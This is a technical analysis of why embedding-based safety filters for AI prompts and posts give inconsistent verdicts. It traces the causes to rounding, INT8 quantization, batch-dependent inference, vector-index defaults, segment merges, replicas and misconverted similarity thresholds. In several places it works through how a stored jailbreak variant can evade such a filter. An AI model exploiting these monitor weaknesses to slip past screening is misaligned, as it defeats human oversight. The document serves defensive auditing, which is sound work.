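Feretzakis and Papaspyridis report a maximum rotation of 0.04° between x86 and ARM, which is probably far too high. That angle corresponds to a cosine of 0.99999976, only four FP32 steps below 1, and even one step below 1 corresponds to 0.02°. The coordinate differences give a tighter limit. If all 384 coordinates of a MiniLM vector changed by $1.9\times10^{-7}$, the vector would turn by about 0.0002°. The same calculation for BGE-M3, with 1,024 coordinates and a maximum difference of $10^{-5}$, gives about 0.02°.

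### Why 8-bit models depend on the rest of the batch

Operators use 8-bit integers (INT8) to make models smaller and faster. On a Raspberry Pi, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis embedded 1,745 short texts with MiniLM in 41.6 seconds using INT8, compared with 72.9 seconds using FP32. The software converts each number to one of 256 levels, and a scale factor sets the spacing between them. In dynamic quantization, the software calculates the scale at run time from the values in the current batch.

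Suppose the largest value in a batch is 4 and the software divides the range from 0 to 4 into 127 equal steps. Each step is about 0.031, so a value of 0.14 rounds to 0.126. If someone else's text in the same batch contains a value of 12, each step grows to about 0.094, and the same 0.14 rounds to 0.094.

The resulting shifts are large. The median cosine between MiniLM's INT8 and FP32 vectors was 0.956, an angle of about 17°. For one text in a thousand, the angle was more than about 25°. Rerunning the same batches of 32 reproduced the vectors exactly, but switching to batches of 64 changed some coordinates by up to 0.03. A change of 0.03 in one coordinate rotates a unit vector by at least 1.7°.

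Static quantization avoids this dependence by fixing the scales in advance from sample data. Embedding each prompt by itself also avoids it but is slower.

### FAISS and the switch between distance formulas

The distance calculation can depend on batch size as well. For exact L2 search, FAISS has two methods. One subtracts the vectors coordinate by coordinate, then squares and adds the differences. The other uses the expansion

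$$\lVert q-v\rVert^2=\lVert q\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2-2\,q\cdot v$$

because a standard linear-algebra library can compute the last term very quickly for many queries at once. Lecture slides from UC Santa Barbara describe the long-standing default, which is the direct method for fewer than 20 queries and the expansion for 20 or more.

FAISS still had this switch in May 2026, when version 1.14.2 made the switching point depend on the dimension of the vectors (*pypi faiss-cpu 1.14.2*). The release also added a new way to divide an exact search among threads when there are few queries, and extended the code that picks instructions to suit the processor at run time. Because of the switch, a filter that checks prompts one at a time may use a different formula from an auditor who submits 1,000 in a single call. Upgrading the package can also change the formula, even if the index file stays the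 same.

The two formulas differ most for entries very close to the query. For example, suppose the query and two stored vectors all have length 1, and the stored vectors are 0.01° and 0.02° from the query. Their squared distances from it are about $3\times10^{-8}$ and $12\times10^{-8}$. The direct method starts from small differences and keeps these two distances distinct. The expansion subtracts two numbers close to 2, and in FP32 its result can only be a multiple of about $12\times10^{-8}$, so it may give both entries the same distance or put them in the wrong order. At 30° from the query, a rounding error of that size corresponds to an angle of less than 0.00001°, so it could only reorder entries that are nearly tied.

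A tie can have wider effects in an approximate index. In an IVF index, FAISS normally uses an exact search to find the group centers nearest to the query. If two centers are almost equally close, a rounding difference could make FAISS search a different group and replace several neighbors at once. Rounding can also change the links in an HNSW graph during construction, so two types of processor could build different graphs from the same file, read in the same order.

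Small discrepancies can also come from software bugs rather than rounding. The same FAISS release fixed a nondeterminism bug in its Python functions for searching preselected IVF groups.

### How close the competing entries are

A shift can change the neighbor list only if it closes the retrieval margin, which is the gap between an entry on the list and one just outside it. In the five-vector example, exact search returned C at 25° and left out D at 40°, so the margin was 15°.

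Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured the margin at the top of the list, for question-answering queries where the correct document ranked first. With all vectors scaled to length 1, their formula is

$$m(q)=\theta_c-\theta_g,\qquad \theta_g=\arccos(q\cdot g),\qquad \theta_c=\min_{c\in C}\arccos(q\cdot c)$$

Here $q$ is the query, $g$ is the correct document (the closest one if there are several) and $C$ is the set of irrelevant documents. The table gives the median margin in five public collections, with a range covering MiniLM and BGE-M3.

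| Collection | Median margin |
|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, Wikipedia passages | 5.2–7.4° |
| SciFact, scientific claims | 5.1–7.2° |
| NFCorpus, medical texts | 3.5–6.3° |
| FiQA, financial questions | 3.3–4.7° |
| ArguAna, debate arguments | 2.1–3.2° |

Between 0% and 5.5% of queries had a margin below 0.04°, depending on the collection and the model. The highest figure came from ArguAna with BGE-M3, where 23 of 420 queries fell below that angle. In 18 of those cases the margin was exactly zero because the collection contained the same text twice. Without such duplicates, no collection had more than 1.2% of its queries below 0.04°. Swapping a document for its copy does no harm in question answering, but it can matter in a moderation library if two moderators gave the same text different labels.

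Feretzakis and Papaspyridis treat a ranking as vulnerable when its margin is smaller than the angle by which a vector may turn. This is the right test for a worst case, in which the competing entry turns straight toward the query. Rounding errors have no reason to point that way. In an embedding with $d$ coordinates, a vector can turn in $d-1$ perpendicular directions, and only one of them leads directly to the query. If it turns by a small angle $\alpha$ in a random direction, its angle to the query typically changes by only about

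$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d-1}}$$

The same holds when the query rotates and the stored entry stays fixed. The formula gives the rough estimates below. The FP16 and BF16 rows assume 768 coordinates, the embedding size of the BGE model that Wang, Tallent and colleagues used.

| Change | Rotation of the embedding | Typical change in angle to one entry |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 on x86 and ARM, MiniLM | at most 0.0002° | 0.00001° |
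| FP32 on GPU and main processor, BGE-M3 | at most 0.02° | 0.0006° |
| FP32 to FP16 | 0.033° | 0.001° |
| FP32 to BF16 | 0.36° | 0.013° |
| FP32 to dynamic INT8, MiniLM | 17° | 0.9° |

Changing hardware while computing in FP32 should therefore affect almost nothing except ties. When only the query's embedding changes, even near-duplicates are fairly unlikely to swap order, because they lie in almost the same direction from the query and its distance to each changes by almost the same amount.

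For INT8 quantization, the worst case can greatly overstate the effect. On SQuAD, 92% of MiniLM queries have a margin below 18°, so a worst-case rotation of that size could change the first result for almost all queries. Noise with no preferred direction would change far fewer. About 17% of the margins are below 2.6°, or roughly 6.5% per degree. If noise moves two entries' angles independently by about 0.9° each, the gap between them narrows by about 0.5° on average, counting any widening as zero. Multiplying 6.5% per degree by 0.5° suggests a new first result for about 3% of queries. Quantization errors are not truly random in direction, so an operator would need to measure the real figure on the filter's own inputs.

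These margins measure the gap between the first and second neighbors, but a voting filter also depends on which entry takes the last place on its list. Gaps between successive neighbors tend to shrink farther from the query. If the number of entries within an angle $\theta$ grows roughly as a power of $\theta$, the typical gap after the $k$th neighbor is about $1/k$ of the gap after the first. For CaseLaw's 16 neighbors, margins of 2° to 7° would then shrink to about 0.1° to 0.5°, which is still well over 100 times the FP32 noise. On the same assumptions, switching to BF16 might swap the 16th and 17th cases for between 1% and 4% of posts. Nobody has published margins for a moderation library, and one full of jailbreak variants could have many more near-ties.

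### Language models turn rounding errors into different words

An embedding model processes each text only once, so a small rounding error usually stays small. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterward builds on that choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can all change a model's responses, even when it always picks the most probable token. The problem is worst in models that write long chains of reasoning.

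Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random token sampling turned off. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

In CaseLaw, a language model describes each post before the search begins, so rounding errors can change the wording of the description. A few different words can move the embedding much farther than rounding could move it directly. Batch effects may explain part of the variation that Lu and colleagues found with general-purpose models, although random sampling of tokens could also produce it. Class-RAG's classifier outputs only one token, so a rounding error can shift its score but cannot change any later words.

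Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to make the GPU routines batch-invariant, so they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, one fixed configuration handles every batch, but it runs about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. Attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, needs a different fix. Ordinary software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 when it needs four cores, and into a different number of parts when the load changes. The batch-invariant version always divides them into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

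With these routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, an 8-billion-parameter model generated 1,000 short texts on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

### How far serving software had adopted the remedy by 2026

Within two weeks, SGLang's developers had added the routines to their open-source package for serving language models, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced only one in every test. The average slowdown was 34% with the two fastest attention routines. LMSYS recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducible research.

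By late 2026 both SGLang and vLLM, another widely used open-source serving package, offered the remedy as an option. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists it as disabled by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels it beta, and operators turn it on with an environment variable. vLLM's version runs on recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel ones, and the version for Huawei's Ascend processors requires special operator packages. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 and 3.2, close relatives of the model behind Class-RAG, but no dedicated embedding models. An operator who serves embeddings this way would have to check them separately.

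Such a check is worthwhile even for supported software. Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried vLLM's first implementation on several small models in *Batch-invariance*, and none was batch-invariant on their machines. They did not test the model the developers had used, and vLLM has since extended its list of tested models.

Batch invariance also doesn't remove differences caused by changing the number of GPUs. Large models often split a sum across several GPUs, so changing the number of GPUs changes how the terms are grouped. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2026) describes this as an open problem for existing batch-invariant routines. A filter may therefore give the same input a different verdict on two GPUs than on four, even with batch invariance switched on.

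Microsoft's *LLM-42* generates text with the ordinary fast routines, then recomputes the tokens with a fixed order of addition and discards any that might differ between runs. The extra work grows with the share of traffic that needs repeatable answers, so a company could use this method for a safety filter's requests and leave its other chatbot traffic at full speed.

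## Why two search libraries return different neighbors for the same vectors

Two search packages can return different neighbor lists for the same vectors and query because they differ in how many links they give each vector, how they compress the vectors and how many candidates they keep during a search. Databases add more variation because they split the reference library into pieces and often keep several copies of it.

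### Default settings

In *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall*, Elliott and Clark (2024) collected the default HNSW settings of 14 systems, including some settings that appear only in source code. The table uses their May 2024 figures for FAISS, hnswlib and OpenSearch. The rows for Elasticsearch and pgvector use newer figures from Elastic's *Dense vector field type* and pgvector's *README.md*. Elasticsearch and OpenSearch are search servers that use Apache Lucene, and pgvector adds vector search to PostgreSQL.

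M is again the number of links per new vector. The build list is the candidate list for insertions, the search list is the candidate list for queries, and k is the number of neighbors requested.

| Software | M | Build list | Search list | Default compression | Metadata filter | Deleted entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAISS | 32 | 40 | 16 | None | During search | Require a rebuild |
| hnswlib | 16 | 200 | 10 | None | During search | Stay until a new vector takes the slot |
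| OpenSearch, Lucene engine | 16 | 512 | k | None | During search | Stay until a merge |
| Elasticsearch | 16 | 100 | Set per query | 1 or 8 bits per coordinate | During search | Stay until a merge |
| pgvector | 16 | 64 | 40 | None | After search | Stay until a vacuum |

A filter that needs 16 neighbors, as CaseLaw does, would search with a candidate list of 16 in FAISS and 40 in pgvector unless its developer changed the settings. Even small differences in the list's size can change the results. In *The num_candidates parameter leads to some confusing query results*, EricTowns asked Elasticsearch for ten neighbors and got some higher-scoring documents with a list of 25 than with a list of 20. The setting only limits how many candidates the search keeps as it moves through the graph. EricTowns had expected it to select the 20 closest documents.

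pgvector searches exactly until someone adds an approximate index. Even then, PostgreSQL estimates the cost of each way to run a query and may scan a small table in full. A filter could therefore switch from exact to approximate search simply because its library has grown. The wording of the query matters too. Sorting by cosine distance in ascending order can use the index, whereas sorting by 1 minus that distance in descending order cannot, although both ask for the same neighbors.

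Pinecone, a managed service, chooses its own index settings, so an auditor cannot copy them to another system.

### The same settings in two packages

Elliott and Clark also ran hnswlib and FAISS with the same settings (M of 16, a build list of 128 and a search list of 10) on seven text collections embedded with 16 models. They scored the top ten results with NDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. For every model, exact search had the highest average score and FAISS the lowest. The gap between hnswlib and FAISS ranged from 0.008 to 0.028.

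The gap of 0.028 between the average scores means that at least 2.8% of the neighbor lists differed, averaged over the collections, since a different list can change one query's score by at most 1. The true share is probably much higher, because losing one document usually changes the score by far less than 1, and losing an irrelevant one may not change it at all. A search list of ten is the shortest that can return ten results, and a longer one would probably narrow the gap.

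### Compression and rescoring

Elastic has changed Elasticsearch's default index type for vectors more than once. In version 9.0, an index of floating-point vectors compressed each coordinate to an 8-bit integer for searching. A later default uses one bit per coordinate for vectors with at least 384 coordinates. The newest default, which requires an Enterprise subscription, replaces the HNSW graph with groups of vectors made by a variant of k-means. If an operator rebuilds an index after an upgrade or license change without choosing an index type, the new index may have a different structure.

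One bit per coordinate can't preserve small differences between vectors, so the software uses the compressed vectors only to pick candidates. It then rescores them, which means computing their distances again from the full vectors kept on disk. With one-bit vectors, Elasticsearch's group-based index collects three times as many candidates as the query needs, or 48 candidates for 16 neighbors. Rescoring can then restore a true neighbor that ranked 40th in the compressed search, but not one that ranked 50th. With two bits the default factor is 1.5, and with four or seven bits there is no rescoring.

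pgvector leaves this to the developer, who can build a one-bit index and write a query that rescores the results. The example in its documentation fetches 20 candidates and keeps five. Two teams could follow the two sets of documentation faithfully and search the same vectors with different numbers of candidates.

The vectors used for rescoring can also differ. Elasticsearch's mode for vector workloads stores them in BF16 by default. Rounding an FP32 vector to BF16 typically changes its direction by about 0.1°, which could reorder neighbors with nearly equal scores.

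### Metadata filters and ties

Many moderation systems search only some of their stored cases, such as those in one language or under one policy. pgvector applies that restriction after searching the index. If 10% of entries match and the search list holds 40, a query returns four results on average, so a safety filter designed for 16 votes would typically have about four. If matching entries were scattered at random, about 8% of queries would get one vote or none.

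Since version 0.8.0, pgvector can continue the search until it has enough matches or has visited about 20,000 rows, but the operator has to turn this on. The operator also chooses between strict ordering by distance and relaxed ordering, which finds more of the true neighbors but may return them slightly out of order. If few entries match, PostgreSQL may instead use an ordinary index on the metadata column and compare the query with every match, which makes the search exact.

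When a search has a condition, Lucene checks it during the graph search and continues until it has enough matching results. Elastic's *Apache Lucene 2025 wrap-up* describes ACORN-1, a new, faster algorithm for these searches. ACORN-1 follows different paths through the graph, so upgrading Lucene can change which matching entries a search finds.

A similar change affects filters that block any input close enough to a stored harmful example. Lucene can return every vector it finds above a chosen similarity, and version 10.5 changed how that search moves through the graph, according to Apache Lucene's migration guide. Version 10.4 used a second threshold to decide which nodes to explore, while 10.5 adapts the search as it runs. A stored example near the blocking threshold could match in one version but not the other.

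Results at equal distance need a separate ordering rule. Lucene normally puts the document with the lower internal number first, but those numbers can change in a merge and differ between copies of an index. PostgreSQL does not guarantee any order among rows at equal distance. In the Pinecone forum thread *Pinecone return results consistency*, Max123 asked whether entries with equal scores always come back in the same order. Max123's tests suggested that they did, but someone replied that approximate search does not guarantee it. When duplicates have opposite labels, their order can decide which label gets the vote.

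### Segments

Lucene stores new entries in batches called segments, and each segment has its own HNSW graph. A query searches every graph and combines the results. Lucene merges small segments into larger ones in the background, as Elastic's *Tune approximate kNN search* explains. The merged segment needs its own graph, so a merge can change neighbor lists just as a scheduled repair can. Merging also removes deleted entries.

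A merge can also change the type of search. Elasticsearch scans very small segments in full instead of using the graph, so it cannot miss an entry there until a merge moves that entry into a larger segment. If an operator changes the compression setting, existing segments keep the old format until a merge rewrites them in the new one, so an index may contain both for a while. For group-based indexes created in version 9.6 or later, Elasticsearch sets the number of bits and the number of extra candidates separately for each merged segment of at least 10,000 vectors.

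Searching several segments at once has made identical queries return different results. The forum post *Recurring searches with the same request for dense_vector exhibit consistency issues* describes a test with 10,000 random vectors on a single Elasticsearch server, with no other copies of the index and no new data. The user sent 100 random queries 100 times each. Results varied between repeats in versions 8.13.4, 8.15.1 and 8.17.0, but not in 8.7.0. Merging the index into one segment made the results stable.

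The cause was the timing of several threads, which searched the segments in parallel and shared their best scores so that each could stop once its segment seemed unlikely to add anything. In a simplified version of the five-vector example, suppose one segment holds A, B and D, and the other holds E and C, with E as its entry point. If the first thread finishes early, the shared scores already include three entries within 40° of the query. The second thread starts at E, which is 60° from the query, so it stops before following the link to C. The list is A, B, D, and a majority vote allows the prompt. If the second thread runs first, it reaches C, the list becomes A, B, C, and the vote blocks the prompt.

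The test probably exaggerated the problem because it used random vectors, which have less structure than real text embeddings. Random vectors with 1,024 coordinates all lie at nearly 90° to a query, and HNSW handles such data badly. In Elliott and Clark's tests on 10,000 synthetic vectors, recall fell by about half as the data approached complete randomness. Lucene's developers fixed the fault in 2025 with a new way of searching multiple segments, which Elastic says made multithreaded searches consistent. Systems running older versions of Lucene may still have the problem.

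### Replicas and shards

A replica is a copy of an index that shares the traffic and takes over if another copy fails. Elasticsearch normally sends the documents to each replica, which builds its own graphs. In the Elastic forum thread *There is a phenomenon in which the results change*, bbasosuho asked why the same vector search gave changing results. Someone replied that the replicas likely had different graphs and suggested always sending a user's queries to the same replica. That would make a safety filter's verdicts more consistent for each user, but two users could still get different verdicts on the same prompt.

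Lucene once took its random seed from the computer's clock, which caused the test failures described earlier. The seed is now fixed, but replicas can still differ because they may divide the same entries into different segments and merge them at different times.

The number of results can differ too. In *Inconsistent k-NN result counts between primary and replica shards*, a user of Amazon's OpenSearch 3.3 service sent the same query to the main copy and then to a replica, with no data changes in between, and got a different number of hits. Someone who replied recommended segment replication, in which the main copy builds each segment and the replicas copy it, including its graph. The copies then match each other, but a rebuilt index may not match the old one. The user in *Neural query brings different counts for same query upon reindexing* had segment replication turned on and still got a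 different count each time the index was rebuilt from the same embeddings.

Differences in the stored data, as well as in the graphs, could change search results. In *[Non deterministic vector search return]*, a user of Weaviate, another vector database, reported changing search results from an installation that kept two copies of the data. The user also found five different embeddings under one supposedly unique ID, so the copies may not have held the same data.

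Large databases also split an index into shards, which separate machines can search. Elastic's *Optimize performance and accuracy* explains that each shard collects its own candidates and returns its best k, which the server merges into one list. With 20 candidates per shard, a four-shard index considers up to 80 candidates instead of 20. An auditor who loads a four-shard library into one shard with the same settings may therefore miss neighbors that the original system found.

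### Ten indexes with the same configuration

The length of the search list can change which neighbors an index returns. In the OpenSearch bug report *[BUG] Inconsistent KNN Search Results Across Identically Configured Indices*, guilhermealbanaz describes ten indexes created in version 2.17.1, each with about 4,000 documents and two shards. The indexes used nmslib, a different HNSW engine from Lucene's, with a search list of 512. The same query returned different top documents in some of the indexes. Raising the search list to 4,096 made the results agree.

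The report does not clearly state that all ten indexes held the same documents, but the workaround suggests they did. Each shard had only about 2,000 vectors, so a list of 4,096 had room for all of them, and the search would have visited every vector it could reach. If the indexes had held different documents, a search that thorough should still have returned different results.

More surprisingly, a list of 512, a quarter of each shard, was too short. The documents described database tables and physical models, and many may have been almost identical. HNSW can form tight clusters of near-duplicates with few links to the rest of the graph, which would make some of them hard to reach. If that was the cause, a collection with hundreds of variants of the same jailbreak could have the same problem.

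Indexes with different graphs can still return the same neighbors. In *k-NN search with different ef_construction, ef_search and m return same results*, a user had two OpenSearch indexes of the same 30 million vectors, one with an M of 16 and a search list of 100, the other with an M of 64 and a search list of 1,024. Both always returned the same 100 results with the same scores. Two approximate indexes agree whenever both find all the true neighbors, even if they follow different links to reach them.

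### An insertion by another transaction

When a program runs the same query twice in one transaction under PostgreSQL's repeatable read isolation level, the second run should ignore changes that other transactions have made in the meantime. The programmer kernelmaker, who blogs about database code, argues that pgvector's HNSW index can break this guarantee.

When someone adds a row, an ordinary PostgreSQL index only gains entries. An older transaction may find a new entry, but it checks whether the row is visible and skips it if not. Inserting a vector into an HNSW graph also changes the links of existing vectors, and the index keeps no record of the old links.

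Suppose a filter running in a transaction searches the five vectors for three neighbors, with a search list of four. The search starts at A, which can hold two links and is linked to B and C. It finds A, B and C, and a majority vote blocks the prompt. Another transaction then inserts F very close to A, and the index replaces A's link to C with a link to F. When the first transaction searches again, it reaches A, B, F and D. It no longer reaches C, although C's row is still visible to the transaction. The search discards F because its row is not visible and returns A, B and D, so the vote allows the prompt.

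kernelmaker worked this out from the code and had not tested it. Readers objected that HNSW is approximate anyway, and that PostgreSQL can already return tied rows in a different order. kernelmaker replied that accepting approximate answers does not mean giving up transaction guarantees, and that the problem here is a different set of rows, not a different order. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but in a real graph C would often have other incoming links, so the effect may be rare. It would matter most for a filter that searches once to reach a verdict and again to record the evidence, because the record could then show neighbors that played no part in the decision.

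kernelmaker suggests that MariaDB may do better because it stores its graph in a table that keeps old versions of each row. MariaDB has had repeatability problems of its own, however. In MariaDB's *Vector select is not always returning the same result set*, a user of version 11.8.5 ran one query several times and got different numbers of rows, though that bug may have had nothing to do with transactions.

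### Copying a threshold from one package to another

Some differences between packages come only from how they report similarity. For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.8 equals a cosine distance of 0.2 and a squared L2 distance of 0.4. FAISS reports the squared L2 distance, while pgvector's L2 operator returns the unsquared distance, 0.632. Elasticsearch converts a cosine to a score of (1 + cosine)/2, which gives 0.9. If its index uses L2 distance, the score is 1/(1 + L2²), or 0.714.

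Suppose a filter blocks any prompt whose cosine similarity with a stored harmful example is at least 0.8, which means an angle of up to 37°. The last column of the table shows what happens if a developer moves the filter to a system that uses a different convention and leaves the threshold at 0.8.

| Value the system reports | Value at a cosine of 0.8 | Rule after the move | Largest angle blocked |
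|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.8 | At least 0.8 | 37° |
| (1 + cosine)/2 | 0.9 | At least 0.8 | 53° |
| 1/(1 + L2²) | 0.714 | At least 0.8 | 29° |
| L2 distance | 0.632 | At most 0.8 | 47° |
| Squared L2 distance | 0.4 | At most 0.8 | 53° |
| Cosine distance | 0.2 | At most 0.8 | 78° |

In Spider-Sense's log, the request to weaken an encryption algorithm had a best match score of 0.6015. If that was a cosine similarity, it would be well below a threshold of 0.8, but Elasticsearch would report it as 0.80075, just above the threshold. The result is worse if a developer switches to a distance without reversing the comparison. A rule that blocks at "0.8 or more" would then allow an exact copy of a stored jailbreak, whose distance is 0, and block prompts unlike anything in the library.

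The same confusion can arise within one system. In *KNN _score not lining up with similarity filter*, an Elasticsearch user found that the reported scores did not match the minimum similarity set in the query, because Elasticsearch applies that minimum to the original cosine or distance rather than to the converted score.

A wrong threshold is a configuration error, not nondeterminism, because it gives the same wrong verdict even when the query is repeated or the index is rebuilt. To tell the two apart, an auditor can convert both systems' scores to angles and compare the neighbor lists. If the entries and angles match but the verdicts differ, the problem is in the decision rule.

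Distance conventions can also make a filter more sensitive to real changes in its neighbor list. In the five-vector example, kNNGuard's weighting by cosine distance gave scores of 0.82 with the exact list and 0.76 with the approximate one. Squared L2 distance would give the same scores, because it is twice the cosine distance and the factor of two cancels. With plain L2 distance, the scores become 0.74 and 0.57. A filter set to block at 0.7 would block the prompt with either list under cosine distance, but under plain L2 distance it would allow the prompt with the approximate list, which is missing C.

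## When a changed neighbor list changes the verdict

A changed neighbor list matters only if it changes the verdict under the filter's decision rule. When the rule is a similarity threshold or a vote among neighbors, simple arithmetic shows which changes to the list can do this. The same arithmetic suggests how to design a filter whose verdicts stay the same when the list changes slightly.

### Missed matches under a similarity threshold

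Take a filter that searches a library of harmful examples and blocks an input if its similarity to any of them reaches a threshold. Let $H$ be the full set of harmful examples and $R$ the ones that an approximate search returns. If the filter computes each similarity exactly, then

$$\max_{h\in R}\cos(q,h)\;\le\;\max_{h\in H}\cos(q,h)$$

because every member of $R$ is also in $H$. An approximate search can lower the highest similarity but never raise it. Whenever its verdict differs from the verdict under exact search, it has allowed something that exact search would have blocked. The same holds for a score built from the three closest harmful examples, as in GuardrailAgent, provided that the score rises with each similarity.

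The result fails if safe and harmful examples share a list of limited length. Suppose the filter fetches only the closest entry, and the two closest are a safe example with similarity 0.92 and a harmful one with 0.90. Exact search returns the safe example, and the filter allows the input. An approximate search that misses the safe example returns the harmful one, and the filter blocks the input. Searching the harmful examples separately avoids this problem.

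The chance that a search miss lets an input through depends on how many stored examples match that input. If the search finds each match with probability $r$, independently of the others, it misses all $m$ of them with probability $(1-r)^m$. At a recall of 0.95, it misses a single match 5% of the time, two matches 0.25% of the time, and three matches 0.0125% of the time. Under this independence assumption, an operator could make missing every match very rare by storing a few variants of each known jailbreak.

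### Why misses come together

Real searches tend to miss several neighbors at once, so the extra variants give less protection than the formula suggests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robustness*, compared indexes on 8.8 million web passages after tuning each to an average recall@10 of 0.9. DiskANN, a graph index, found all ten true neighbors for 76.6% of queries and none of them for 4.8%. If misses were independent, it would have found all ten for about 35% of queries and none for one in ten billion.

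Wang and colleagues examined some of the failed queries in HNSW and found that the search had ended in the wrong region of the graph. It stopped at a node whose links led no closer to the query, so it never reached any of the true neighbors. Variants of one jailbreak have similar embeddings and sit close together in the graph, so a search that ends in the wrong region can miss them all.

Indexes that divide the vectors into groups spread their misses more evenly across queries, because a search that opens several nearby groups usually finds at least some true neighbors. ScaNN, an index of this type, missed all of them for only about 0.9% of the same queries at the same average recall. Graph indexes more often returned a nearly perfect list. A threshold filter needs only one match, so at equal average recall it may be safer with a grouped index. But these collections are far larger than most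 moderation libraries, and the rates could be much lower in a small one.

Misses caused by unreachable entries also persist from one search to the next. Xiao and colleagues note that such entries rarely arise when HNSW first builds an index, so a full rebuild would probably make them reachable again. The filter would then start blocking a prompt it had allowed for months.

Searches on unfamiliar inputs miss their recall target even more often. In *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, Loh and Lee (2026) tuned several indexes to an average recall of 0.99, then counted the queries that fell below that level when retrieving 100 neighbors. When test queries resembled the ones used for tuning, 5% to 19% fell short. When they tuned the indexes with stored vectors and then ran real queries of a different kind, such as text searches for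 images, the share rose to between 51% and 99.6%.

A moderation team makes the same mistake if it measures recall by searching for its own stored examples. Tuning on 1,000 real queries brought the share back to 4.5–18.7% when the index could reach the target. A filter's recall test should therefore use real prompts or posts, including recent attempts to evade the filter.

### Compressed distances can cause errors in both directions

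The one-sided result also depends on exact similarities. An index that stores one bit per coordinate can only estimate them, and an estimate can be too high as well as too low. For codes made after a random rotation of the vectors, Loh and Lee give the error as

$$\hat\rho-\rho=\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\kappa\,\zeta$$

where $\rho$ is the true cosine, $\hat\rho$ is the estimate, and $\kappa$ depends on the code. The random quantity $\zeta$ has a standard deviation of 1 and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

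For embeddings of 1,024 numbers, $\kappa$ is about 0.024 if the codes describe the vectors themselves rather than their offsets from a group center. Near a cosine of 0.8, the typical error is then about 0.014. A harmful example with a true similarity of 0.79 would appear to reach a threshold of 0.80 in roughly a quarter of randomly rotated indexes, and the filter would wrongly block the input.

Rescoring the candidates removes these false matches and makes the errors one-sided again, at the cost of a few distance calculations per input.

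### How many replaced neighbors a vote can survive

In a vote, replacing one neighbor can take a vote from the leading label and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the leading label has $s_a$ votes and the runner-up has $s_b$, the result survives any $j$ replacements as long as

$$j\le\left\lceil\frac{s_a-s_b}{2}\right\rceil-1$$

This bound assumes that ties go against the current leader. If ties go in its favor, the numerator increases by 1. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved the bound for attackers who tamper with the stored examples, in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. The same arithmetic applies when an index misses true neighbors and returns others instead.

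If 13 neighbors vote 9–4 for unsafe, the majority survives any two replacements, which can narrow it to 7–6 at most. Three replacements change the verdict, to 6–7, only if all three lost neighbors were unsafe and all three new ones are safe. The table shows how likely a flip is if the index loses neighbors at random and their replacements have the same proportions of safe and unsafe labels as the original list.

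| Original vote | One replaced | Two replaced | Three replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–6 | 25% | 31% | 33% |
| 8–5 | 0 | 5% | 9% |
| 9–4 | 0 | 0 | 0.9% |
| 10–3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some filters, such as CaseLaw, let a neighbor vote only if it is similar enough. If a lost neighbor's replacement doesn't qualify, the leader loses a vote but the runner-up gains none. A 9–4 majority can then lose four neighbors instead of two and remain a majority, although the filter may send the post to a reviewer if too few voters remain.

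When only three neighbors vote, changing one can flip a 2–1 verdict. *Like a Good Nearest Neighbor* (Bates and Gurevych, 2023) included such a vote among the content moderation methods it compared, after finding that three neighbors worked best during development. On images of handwritten digits, *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) reports that the number of replaced examples a vote can tolerate grows almost in proportion to the number of neighbors, while accuracy falls slightly.

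A longer list protects well against scattered misses, because they partly cancel out as the lead grows. It helps much less when a search loses half the list at once, because doubling the number of neighbors then doubles both the lead and the number of replacements.

Recall predicts these flips imperfectly because it does not take the neighbors' labels into account. If an index replaces one unsafe example with another, recall falls but the vote stays the same. *ANN Search* (2026) makes a related criticism, that recall does not measure how similar the returned items are to the missed ones.

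### Votes weighted by distance

kNNGuard gives closer neighbors more weight, so the bound has to count weight instead of votes. Let $W_H$ be the total weight of the harmful neighbors on the exact list and $W_S$ the total weight of the safe ones. Let $L_j$ be the sum of the $j$ largest harmful weights, and let $w_k$ be the weight of the last neighbor on the list. With exact distances, any replacement is at least as far away as that last neighbor, so it weighs at most $w_k$. If the filter blocks when the harmful share of the weight exceeds $t$, the block survives any $j$ replacements when

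$$(1-t)(W_H-L_j)>t\,(W_S+j\,w_k)$$

With equal weights and $t=0.5$, this reduces to the rule that the lead must exceed $2j$.

Weighting votes by inverse distance can make a verdict depend on one neighbor. Suppose 13 neighbors include one harmful example at a cosine distance of 0.01, with four more harmful examples and eight safe ones at 0.2. The closest example has a weight of 100 and the others 5 each, so the harmful share is 120/160, or 0.75, and the filter blocks the input. If the search misses the closest example and returns another safe one at 0.2, the share falls to 20/65, or 0.31, and the filter allows the input. An unweighted vote would have allowed it in both cases, by 8 to 5 with the first list and 9 to 4 with the second.

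The same thing can happen in the five-vector example, where missing A would lower the weighted score from 0.82 to 0.34.

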